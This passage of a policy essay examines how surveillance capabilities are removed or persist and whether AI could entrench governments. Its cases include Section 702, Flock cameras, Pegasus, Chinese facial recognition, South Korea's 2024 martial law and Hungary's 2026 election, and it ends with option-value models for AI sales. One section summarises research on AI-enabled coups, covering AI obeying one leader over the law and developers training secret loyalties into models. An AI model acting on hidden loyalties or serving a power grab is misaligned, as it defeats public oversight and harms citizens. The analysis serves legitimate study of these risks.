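Congress may restore the law before any of this matters. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and the new majority would probably reform Section 702. Supporters of Section 702 want to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new majority takes over, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). They include Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden and others want agencies to get a warrant before searching the material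 for Americans' communications. That proposal failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include an extension.

Insurance theory only partly explains this. Most Democrats became less willing to renew the power once they distrusted the person who would hold it. Himes and Warner belong to the same party and have the same president to fear, but they see the intelligence and may expect a Democrat to receive it in 2029. A party that hopes to regain office soon has a reason to keep the system working.

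The clause ended the authority to collect data, but it did not require the agencies to delete what they already had. A stricter version would make court approvals expire on the same day as the law and set a date for deletion, as Britain's act did.

### Attempts still under way

Some of the most active removals in the United States are local. Police can search records from Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in many towns. By late September 2026, more than 150 places had suspended or ended their contracts with Flock, according to *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO reports that the country has roughly 120,000 to 140,000 such cameras and that Flock manages 80% to 85% of them, which would be about 96,000 to 119,000.

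City councils have an unusually good motive to end these contracts, because they answer to the drivers whom the cameras record, while much of the benefit of a national network goes to police elsewhere. In August 2025 an Illinois audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to the state's camera data, and the Chicago suburb of Evanston ended its contract with the company. Flock removed cameras and then reinstalled them without permission, so the city ordered it to take them down and covered them in the meantime.

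A council can remove only its own cameras, so drivers from Evanston still pass cameras in neighbouring towns and at some large shops. A city that has only paused its contract could have the network back in days. The cancellations make the network less complete, and they would matter much more if enough neighbouring cities also cancelled.

In Poland, the new government's leaders came from the side the old government had spied on. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, and parliament opened an inquiry into the Pegasus spyware the next month. The justice minister reported in April 2024 that Polish services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That September the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous ruling party had chosen, held that the inquiry was unlawful, and former officials cited the ruling when they refused to testify. The court thus provided what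 Ginsburg calls insurance for parties that lose power, but it protected people suspected of abusing the spyware.

By then Poland had most likely already lost Pegasus, because NSO is thought to have ended the contract. The inquiry can therefore punish misuse and perhaps deter it, but it cannot take Pegasus away, and it does not prevent a later government from buying something similar. Prosecutors have also pursued the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, partly over the 25 million złoty from a fund for crime victims that helped pay for the spyware. That case may make later ministers hesitate before approving another purchase.

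The most ambitious American proposals would change the law on data that agencies already hold. Ozer (2025) identifies the exception for "routine use" and weak enforcement as problems with the Privacy Act of 1974. In February 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Trahan, 2026), which describes officials combining facial recognition and social media scans with data from tax, social security and health agencies, and proposes ten ways to strengthen the act. In September the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba argued in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

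The act now protects only citizens and permanent residents, so extending it to more people would help. Independent oversight has been harder to secure since the Slaughter ruling, unless Congress assigns it to its own auditor.

Timing is the larger obstacle. Democrats have the strongest motive to restrict the executive while Trump is president, but he can veto their bills until January 2029. If a Democrat then takes office, the party will be able to pass the reforms but will have less reason to. The best opportunity may come in late 2028, if Republicans expect to lose the presidency and want protection from a Democratic president.

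A bargain with the agencies might work sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation presents the Government Surveillance Reform Act as a way to stop AI from concentrating power. The bill would reform Section 702 and stop agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The think tank suggests offering the FBI and the intelligence agencies less internal red tape in return, so they would gain something by cooperating, which they wouldn't under a plain prohibition.

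### Which removals last

| Case | Deletion or suspension | Number of copies | Legal force | How easily a government could rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British identity register | Deletion | Few, all under government control | Statute with a deadline | Slowly, at great expense and in public |
| South African bombs | Dismantling, though the uranium remains | Six bombs and part of a seventh | Treaty with inspections | Over years, with a high risk of discovery |
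| Total Information Awareness | End of the programme, but not of all its tools | Unknown | Spending ban with a secret exception | Easily, where the tools survived |
| NSA telephone records | End of bulk collection, with later deletion of newer records | The NSA's, plus each company's own records | Statute | Fairly easily, with a new law |
| Section 702 | Suspension at most, from March 2027 | Held by several agencies | Expiry date | Almost at once, by renewal |
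| Flock contracts | Often only suspension | Thousands of agencies share the network | Decisions by city councils | Within days or weeks |
| Pegasus in Poland | Probable loss of the supplier's service | Unknown, for data already taken from phones | Inquiries and prosecutions | By finding another supplier |

In the two clearest successes, few copies of the system existed, they were physically destroyed, and somebody checked the destruction. In both cases, the outgoing or incoming leaders also expected to gain little from keeping the system. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, but the leaders' lack of motive may have mattered most, since a government that badly wanted to keep the register could have found a reason to delay shredding it.

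An agency can erase a trained model's weights as thoroughly as Britain erased its disks, but copies may remain in back-ups, with contractors or on other classified networks. If there are ten copies and inspectors have an independent 95% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance that they erase all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. One remaining copy is enough to restore the rest. Erasing every copy of a general-purpose model would still achieve little, because the agency could buy another.

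Deletion matters more for a model that an agency has trained on people's records. The model can retain some of what it learned about them after the records are erased, so a law that required the agency to erase only the records would leave part of the capability in place. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission can't give the Pentagon the same order, so Congress would have to require deletion by statute and let a court enforce it.

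Agencies can rebuild linked data after deleting it. Britain could shred its register because officials had collected those records only for the register. Deleting the links between tax, health and immigration files might take an afternoon, but the tax office still needs its files, and AI is making it much quicker to match them again. Deletion therefore works best on records that an agency can't simply collect again, such as the taxpayers' addresses that ICE obtained from the IRS. For other records, the law has to forbid agencies from relinking the files and let the people in them sue when an agency does.

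## Whether AI can make a government harder to remove

The capability removals that lasted mostly came just after or just before power changed hands. Britain's coalition had been in office for less than a year when it shredded the identity register, and de Klerk dismantled South Africa's bombs as majority rule approached. A capability that kept its holder in office would therefore also prevent its own removal, and its persistence would become lock-in.

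### How persistence could become lock-in

AI could make a government less likely to lose office by making opponents easier to find and by replacing people who might refuse an order. A government that expects to stay in office has little reason to give up the capability. Staying longer would give it time to collect more records and automate more jobs, which would make it even less likely to lose office.

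Let h be the chance that a government loses power in a given year, and e the share of that risk that the capability removes. If both stay constant, the government can expect to last

1 / (h(1 − e)) years

If a government has a 10% chance of being removed each year, it can expect to last ten years. If AI removes half of that risk, the government can expect to last 20 years, and if AI removes 90% of it, 100 years. AI could therefore keep a bad government in office much longer without making it close to permanent. To make it close to permanent, AI would have to remove almost all of the risk, or remove a growing share of it as the government automated more of its work.

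East Germany shows that extensive surveillance alone does not guarantee a government's survival. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that by 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, at least half a million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. The Stasi knew who many of the government's opponents were, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces let them pass. The government collapsed that autumn. AI could do much of the Stasi's surveillance with a small fraction of the staff, but insufficient surveillance did not cause the collapse.

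### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied purchases of facial recognition by prefectures, the level of government below the provinces. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software.

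Local security agencies bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Something else, such as an economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. When they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

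It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest the same sort of weather produced in prefectures with more and less facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of accumulated AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when the agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security also made no detectable difference, which makes it less likely that well-run places simply have both more technology and less unrest.

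Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and more of their new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI replaces the people a government depends on, although nobody knows whether the patrol officers the forces didn't hire would have refused any orders.

The study found a second feedback effect through the suppliers. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Security spending in response to unrest in one Chinese city can therefore help fund products that other governments buy.

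The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and in two of its four versions it was significant only at the 10% level. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. A dispute over wages in one city rarely threatens the Communist Party, and a government can have fewer such disputes without being any harder to overthrow.

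### Digital repression and the survival of dictatorships

Evidence on survival itself has to come from comparing countries. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combined six of V-Dem's expert ratings into an index of digital repression, which covers monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media and the internet. The data on dictatorships run from 2001 to 2017.

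Protests became less likely when dictatorships increased their digital repression. A one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a year by four to six percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Torture and political killing rose at the same time, probably because better information helps a regime identify whom to arrest. Digital tools therefore seem to add to violent repression rather than replace it.

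Dictatorships that used more digital repression were less likely to collapse. Each additional unit on the digital repression index was associated with a yearly risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of only 3.7%. If that effect were causal, it would lengthen a typical regime's expected life from about 27 years to 42. But within individual regimes over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between regimes also lost its significance under other standard methods. Perhaps secure dictatorships have more time and money to build digital repression systems. The data include only 41 collapses, too few to rule out a modest effect.

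Kendall-Taylor and colleagues make a bolder case in their article for general readers. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. Of 91 dictatorships in power between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and those that survived used more digital repression on average. Neither finding shows that the technology kept regimes in power. Many of the longest-lived regimes, including those in China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, were already decades old in 2000, so digital tools cannot explain how they lasted until then.

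The index also measures AI poorly. A government can score highly by switching off the internet, which requires no AI, and the data end before language models could read and summarise a population's messages. The small effects in these data are therefore weak evidence that current AI would have small effects.

### The officers who refused in South Korea

Martial law in South Korea in December 2024 is a recent example of how much can depend on a few people refusing orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it late on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the legislators out, and that he had not passed the order on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior had given him a similar order. Cho told reinforcements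 not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.

Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, said that the chief of military counterintelligence had read him a list of people to arrest, mostly politicians, and asked for help locating them. Hong did not help. Yoon has disputed these accounts. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

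The refusals were only part of the reason the plan failed. Most of the soldiers obeyed the order to go to the Assembly, where crowds and parliamentary staff slowed them down. But the plan needed many people to act quickly, and several in the middle of the chain of command stalled.

AI could take over some of these jobs much sooner than others. A government with linked data could find the people on a list by searching records of their phones, payments and number plates, and would have little need to ask someone like Hong. Dragging 190 people out of a building still takes soldiers. The capabilities that developers now sell would therefore weaken the check that Hong provided well before the one that Kwak provided.

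### AI workers loyal to one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, who can desert, leak or strike. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup with almost no human support. The new ruler could then ignore a general strike and eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup.

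An elected leader might get such systems without announcing any plan to seize power. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the president insists as commander-in-chief that they obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, and nobody notices the gap until the president gives an unlawful order. A coup would not require an all-robot army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

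The second mechanism is exclusive access. If a handful of officials had AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and weapons design, they could outmanoeuvre courts, rivals and the rest of the armed forces. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and companies to keep their most dangerous models from the public. The officials with access might then be the only people in the country who knew what the models could do. Forethought also describes how a company's executives could train secret loyalties into a model that the government then buys. The dangerous successor would then be the developer or someone inside it.

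All this depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, and Forethought wrote in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of that. Models have improved much since then, particularly at hacking, but no army is known to have robots that could replace its infantry. The report's argument is about incentives and possible technology, and it uses hypothetical scenarios instead of data. Its claim that human reluctance has been a crucial check on power fits what happened in Seoul, but many more cases would be needed to show how often such reluctance decides the outcome.

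Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model cannot control everything. This helps protect a government from a disloyal developer, but it gives the public less protection if the government itself is disloyal. Such a government could switch to another supplier's model whenever one refused an order, unless every supplier had trained its models to refuse the same orders.

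### How long a locked-in government could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most extreme claim about duration. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could let an institution pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument that AI could make a government harder to remove starts from the usual causes of institutional change: rulers die, their successors want different things, subordinates rebel and foreigners invade. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators could store exact copies to consult whenever a later version seemed to be drifting from the original goals. AI police and soldiers trained on those goals would have no reason to rebel.

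Digital storage makes the claim about copying quite plausible. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given period, and then restores all three to whatever the majority show. The chance that corrupted copies form the majority is about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%, and it keeps falling quickly as more are added. Human institutions have nothing similar, since each generation has to teach its principles to the next.

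The rest of the argument requires much more. Developers would have to make AI reliably pursue a chosen set of goals, which they cannot yet do. The institution would also need enough military and economic power to defeat any outside challenge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined most of the world's major powers agreeing to establish it, which is very different from a single government inheriting a contract. They discussed what is technically possible and did not claim it was likely.

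In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, and AI-enabled autocracy is one of the dangers they list. Elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now, so a president with a four-year term might have access to decades of new technology before voters had a chance to object. If they are right about the speed, the prospect of another election becomes a much weaker safeguard against a bad government, though slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt.

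### Elections in Poland and Hungary

Poland's 2023 election counts against the simplest version of the lock-in argument. Law and Justice had governed since 2015, and had weakened the courts and made public television favor the party. In October 2023 it won the most votes, about 35%, but its opponents together won 248 of the 460 seats and formed a government in December. Law and Justice had most likely lost access to the Pegasus spyware before the vote, so the election only partly tested how much surveillance could help it stay in power.

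Hungary was a harder test because Viktor Orbán had been in power for 16 years and his party, Fidesz, had expressly designed its system to outlast its time in office, as Carothers (2026) writes in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*. In the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), ODIHR election observers found "no level playing field". The ruling party had benefited from biased media, state resources and the misuse of voters' personal data. In 2024 the authorities had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies without an independent body. Political actors also spread AI-generated videos, some warning of what would happen if the opposition won.

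The state also had surveillance tools. According to VSquare, an investigative outlet, Hungarian authorities had used Webloc, which tracks phones through advertising data, since at least early 2022 and renewed the licences in March 2026. DW's *Hungary's government accused of spying on opposition* (2026) reported allegations that a Hungarian intelligence service had tried to infiltrate Tisza, the main opposition party. It is uncertain who was responsible, though Átlátszó's *Private Intelligence Service linked to minister Antal Rogán may have been spying* (2026) cited sources who blamed a private unit close to the secret services.

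Tisza won anyway on 12 April 2026. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives it 53.2% of the party-list vote against 38.6% for Fidesz and its ally, on a record turnout of 79.6%. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats (71%), more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, because the electoral law magnifies the winner's majority. Fidesz had written that law in 2011, and it had helped to entrench the party.

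The spying may even have backfired. Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up* recounts how Bence Szabó, a police captain in the cybercrime division, described the operation on camera. A journalist who worked on the story told GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, that the interview was "a catalyst" for others. A soldier came forward about abuses in the military, and two of Tisza's IT specialists, whose homes the security services had raided, also spoke out. Nobody can say how many votes this changed, but it shows that when a government uses people to spy on its opponents, any of those people may expose it.

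Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, became prime minister in May. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) credits his constitutional majority for how quickly he reshaped the state. His government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to intimidate civil society groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) warned in June that many Orbán loyalists, including the president, were still in office and could obstruct reform. Magyar would have found reform much harder with 55% of the seats.

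Magyar's government has presumably also inherited the surveillance licences that its predecessor renewed a few weeks before the election. If so, Hungary is an example of surveillance tools outlasting the government that bought them without keeping it in power.

Orbán won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 before he lost in 2026, and Law and Justice was re-elected in 2019. Between them they won four of the six elections they faced as incumbents, so their two defeats don't show that such governments usually lose. The defeats do show that a party can lose office despite large advantages in media, money and surveillance. They are weak evidence about more advanced AI, because both governments still relied on human police officers, civil servants and election workers. In Hungary, observers rated the voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, which suggests that election workers there mostly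 did their jobs properly.

### Whether evidence from autocracies carries over

China's results may not apply to a democracy in decline. Facial recognition deters protesters if they expect the police to detain them afterwards and no court to release them. But the threat to a government that still has to win elections is that millions of people can vote against it in secret. A system that identifies them all is of little use unless officials are willing to punish them or falsify the count. Even among dictatorships, elections ended 19 of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, and protests ended ten. Many of those elections, however, followed mass protests.

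AI could still help the government of a declining democracy before election day. It could find damaging material about candidates, choose which companies or charities to investigate, or identify the officials most likely to leak. A government that needs to shift only a few per cent of the vote has more use for this kind of help than for mass arrests. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues say their research also links digital tools to a higher risk of backsliding in fragile democracies, but the article gives no figures. The link may also not be causal, since the governments most inclined to backslide may be the ones that buy the tools.

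Frantz and colleagues compared how much digital repression governments used with how much they were technically able to use, and found that democracies used less than they could. A less scrupulous successor government could therefore expand digital repression without buying anything new.

### AI in the hands of opponents and auditors

New technology also benefits a government's opponents. Social media helped protesters bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s. Tisza, a new party with little access to state media, built its campaign around social media. AI can give a small opposition party research, translation and legal drafting that only a large one could once afford. It can also help journalists search company records and public contracts for corruption, which Carothers calls a primary reason Fidesz lost support.

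Dependence on digital systems can also weaken a regime. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that digital authoritarianism creates systemic risks for the governments that adopt it and will become their "Achilles' Heel". A police force that relies on one platform can lose its surveillance everywhere at once if the platform fails or a hacker gets in. An autocrat who has replaced many officials with software also depends on whoever maintains it.

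Similar AI models do not give a government and its opposition similar power. An opposition party can buy the same chatbot as the interior ministry, but it lacks the ministry's tax files, camera records and authority to make arrests. A government also gains if AI lets it manage with fewer people, while an opposition movement can use AI to help persuade people but still needs millions of them to vote or march.

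Auditors can do their work more easily if the law gives them the logs of government AI and they can use other models to read them. But regimes can use the same methods to watch their own staff, and Frantz and colleagues list monitoring insiders among the uses of digital repression. A ministry that could spot an unusual search or a late-night file transfer might have caught Szabó before he spoke to anyone. If a model had run the investigation instead, there would have been no police captain to talk about it.

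## How to weigh a transfer that may be irreversible

A company asked in 2025 to sell Hungary a surveillance system could not have known whether Orbán or an elected successor would be using it a year later, but it would have known by May 2026. If it could never take the system back, it had a reason to wait those few months before agreeing to the sale.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, beginning with the development of forests and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with land that people can develop but cannot later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible choices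 too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The reasoning needs only two periods, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out. A landowner chooses now whether to develop or preserve, and by the second period knows what each use is worth. An owner who preserved can still choose the better use, while one who developed is stuck. If D and P are the second-period values of development and preservation, and E means the average over what might happen, an owner who has preserved gains

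E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

from learning before choosing again. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the best result of choosing beforehand. The difference, called *option value*, is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding. In a passage quoted in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, they call this loss "an opportunity cost" that belongs in the cost of the investment.

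A firm that builds a factory too early loses its own money, but if an AI system sold to a government is misused, most of the harm falls on people who were not party to the sale. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to society. A developer has little commercial reason to count the option value of waiting, so it would have to choose to do so, or a regulator would have to require it.

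### An example with two governments

Suppose a developer can supply a capability to a good government, and one more government will follow. The capability is worth 10 to the public in each period under a good government and does 100 of harm under a bad one. The second government has a 15% chance of being bad, which is what a yearly risk of 4% adds up to over a four-year term. These numbers are invented.

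If the developer supplies now and can never withdraw, the expected value is

10 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = 3.5

If it waits and supplies the second government only if that government is good, the value is

0.85 × 10 = 8.5

If it supplies now and has an 80% chance of withdrawing the capability from a bad government before any harm occurs, the value is

10 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 0.2 × 100 = 15.5

A developer that considered only selling now or refusing forever would sell, since selling is worth 3.5 and refusing is worth nothing. Waiting would be better than either, because the developer would lose a benefit of 10 but avoid an expected harm of 15.

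| Chance of a bad successor | Irrevocable supply now | Waiting | Supply with 80% chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 20% | −2 | 8 | 14 |
| 30% | −13 | 7 | 11 |

Waiting is better than supplying a capability irrevocably once the chance of a bad successor government exceeds 10%. Above about 18%, irrevocable supply is worse than never supplying it. Between those two figures, option value, the value of being able to decide later, favors waiting even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would approve the sale.

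The 10% threshold is simply the benefit of one period divided by the harm. If b is the benefit, H the harm and p the chance of a bad successor, irrevocable supply beats waiting only if

b > pH

The answer therefore depends as much on the size of the harm as on the odds. The yearly breakdown rates measured for democracies since 2000 add up to between 5% and 9% over four years. At those rates, the developer should supply an average democracy at once if the harm is 100, but wait if it is 200. Lock-in could easily double the harm by keeping a bad government in office twice as long.

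Economists disagree slightly about what to call the gain from waiting. In the example, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 5, the amount by which waiting is worth more than the better of the two immediate choices, selling for good or refusing for good. Fisher's formula gives 8.5 because it counts only what a developer that has not yet sold gains by learning who the successor is. Fisher regards the two measures as formally equivalent. The OECD chapter treats them as distinct but related, which fits this example better.

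The chance that withdrawal works matters more than either definition. At a 15% risk, withdrawal has to work only slightly more than one time in three for immediate supply to beat waiting. It also has to work quickly. If half the harm happened before every successful withdrawal, the value of withdrawable supply would fall from 15.5 to 9.5, barely better than waiting. The first column of values applies to a copy on a classified network, where Anthropic had no means of withdrawing Claude.

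### When waiting is costly or teaches nothing

The example already includes the benefit lost by waiting, but a delay might do much more harm than that. The OECD chapter illustrates this with global warming. Governments that wait for better science avoid wasting money they cannot recover, but the warming that happens meanwhile may be irreversible too. Amodei's argument for arming democracies has the same structure, because a country that loses a war while its suppliers hesitate cannot refight it with better tools.

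Suppose that going without the capability for one period adds a 2% chance of a military defeat that does 250 of harm. The expected harm is 5, which lowers the value of waiting from 8.5 to 3.5, the same as the value of irrevocable supply. The threshold for waiting rises from 10% to 15%. With a 4% chance of defeat, it rises to 20%. So the dispute between Amodei and his critics is partly about how likely a lost war and a bad successor are, and no one has a good estimate of the chance of a lost war.

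Waiting also gains nothing if the decision-maker cannot learn more in the meantime, according to the OECD chapter. An election shows who will govern next, but it may not show whether a new leader will respect the courts. A developer that waited for Orbán's first victory would have seen an elected prime minister of a European democracy, and might not have learned how he would later treat the courts.

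The two-period example understates the difficulty because the second government also has a successor. If a third government has its own independent 15% chance of being bad, irrevocable supply now is worth 10 − 6.5 − 6.5 = −3. A developer that waits until after the next election faces the same decision about the election after that, and if it insisted on seeing every successor first, it would never sell anything. A more practical rule would be to supply one government at a time, on terms the developer can enforce, and decide again after each election.

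Those terms have to hold in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, warns that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the decision maker has a credible right to choose later, a limited loss, and a meaningful choice when the time comes. If a president can order a developer to continue, the developer does not have a credible right to stop.

In the same model, companies can also run a pilot at limited cost and learn from it, instead of deploying or waiting. A developer could similarly offer an agency a narrow service on its own servers. If the contract allowed monitoring, the developer might learn whether officials kept to the agreed limits. But it would not learn who was going to win the next election, and an agency that cooperated under this government could become abusive under the next.

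In most real sales, a developer can choose how many agencies to supply and how much to connect. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that for such partial choices, too, it is usually true that the more someone expects to learn, the more their first step should preserve their freedom to choose later. Earlier economists had found many exceptions, but Narain and colleagues think the genuine ones are rare in practice.

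Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion for a whole society that learns about a technology's risks over time. They argue that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is proportional to the gains in productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, contrary to the usual instinct about AI. But a country with a hostile rival would also have to consider what the rival gains in the meantime.

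### Why a government builds what its opponents may inherit

The buyer, too, has to consider how its successors might use the capability. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson have modelled this problem for the state's power to collect taxes, and their reasoning applies to other capabilities that outlast a government.

Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, imagine a country divided into two equal groups. The group in office can spend money now on tax auditors and similar institutions, which will let the next government collect more. Let q be the chance that the group loses office before then. An extra unit of future revenue is worth

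v = fa + 2(1 − f)(1 − q)

to the group now in office. Here f is the chance that the country will badly need something that benefits everyone, such as defence, and a is the value of each unit spent on it. In that case any government would spend the revenue on the common need. Otherwise the group in office takes the revenue for itself. Each of its members then gets two units for every unit collected per person, because the group is half the population, and the other group gets nothing. Since both groups pay the tax, the investment is worthwhile only if v exceeds 1.

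With f at 20% and a at 3, a government with a 20% chance of losing office values the extra revenue at 1.88, so it invests. A government with a 90% chance of losing values the revenue at 0.76 and invests nothing, because it would mostly be building a tool for its opponents to use against it.

Limits on the successor change this result. If the constitution entitled the group out of office to half of whatever the government handed out, the value would be 1.4 for both governments, however likely they were to lose power. The weak government would start to invest, and the secure one would invest less than before. Besley and Persson prove a more general version in *The Origins of State Capacity*, showing that the risk of losing power discourages investment less where the political system protects whoever is out of office.

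Besley and Persson illustrate the effect of security in office with eighteenth-century Britain. The Whigs dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, and taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income in that period. Countries with a history of foreign wars also tend to have heavier income taxes today, which fits the idea that governments build capacity for common needs. They do not claim that these correlations are causal. They also knew of no systematic evidence on the prediction that matters most here, that protections for minorities weaken the effect of turnover.

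If the model is right, strong courts and independent watchdogs restrain a government but also make it safer for that government to build something its opponents will inherit. By the logic of political insurance, a government that might lose the next election should want limits that would bind its opponents. A developer could therefore use a government's response to lasting limits as a test of whether it expects to lose power. If it wants the capability but resists every such limit, it may not expect to lose, although it could also be in a hurry or find the limits badly designed.

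The model fits a tax office better than a surveillance system because it treats the chance of losing power as fixed. If a surveillance system cut the weak government's chance of losing from 90% to 30%, the value of building it would rise from 0.76 to 1.72. The government with the least reason to build a tax office would then have a strong reason to build a surveillance system. Besley and Persson's paper on conflict has a later version in which both groups can invest in violence to win or keep power, which is closer to the problem of AI. In every version, though, the government considers mainly its own group. It may buy a capability that is good for the group and bad for the country, so a developer can't take the purchase as evidence that the successor risk is acceptable.

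### If another developer would supply anyway

The calculations so far assume that if one developer refuses, the government will not get the capability. But after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, models from OpenAI and others replaced Claude, so a refusal may change very little.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would supply the same capability immediately and irreversibly. If the first developer waits, the public gets an outcome worth 3.5 with 90% probability and one worth 8.5 with 10% probability, or 4.0 on average. Waiting is only 0.5 better than supplying, a tenth of the original difference of 5. Any loss from waiting greater than 0.5 would outweigh that advantage. The developer might lose money that funds its safety research, or influence over how the government uses AI.

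Arms exporters have long argued that if they refuse a sale, someone else will make it. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* describes this as a fundamental assumption of American arms sales policy. The Trump administration used the argument in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth* (2023) recounts that episode and argues that the reasoning is flawed and exaggerates the risks of refusing. The philosopher James Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument, because the victims of an oppressive buyer are supposedly no worse off for the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, he argues that it often fails to justify selling to such regimes.

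*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines British politicians' claim that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible and "even laudable". An AI developer could make a similar claim if it would displace a less careful rival. The argument is reasonable when the developer supplies on better terms than the rival would, but much less convincing when it has dropped those terms to win the contract.

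The 90% chance of replacement also depends on what the developer sells. That figure may be too low for a model, but it is probably too high for a platform such as Maven, which is much harder to replace. If the chance were 30%, a refusal would keep 70% of its effect.

Developers could increase the effect of refusing by acting together. If three rivals are each equally likely to step in, independently of one another, a 90% chance that at least one does so implies a probability of about 54% for each. If one rival joined the refusal, the chance of replacement would fall to about 78%, roughly doubling the effect of refusing. If two joined, the effect would be more than four times the original, and if all three joined, refusal would have its full effect. The last company to join therefore makes the largest difference, but it also has the most to gain by staying out, because it would be the government's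 only supplier. An agreement among competitors not to sell might also break competition law.

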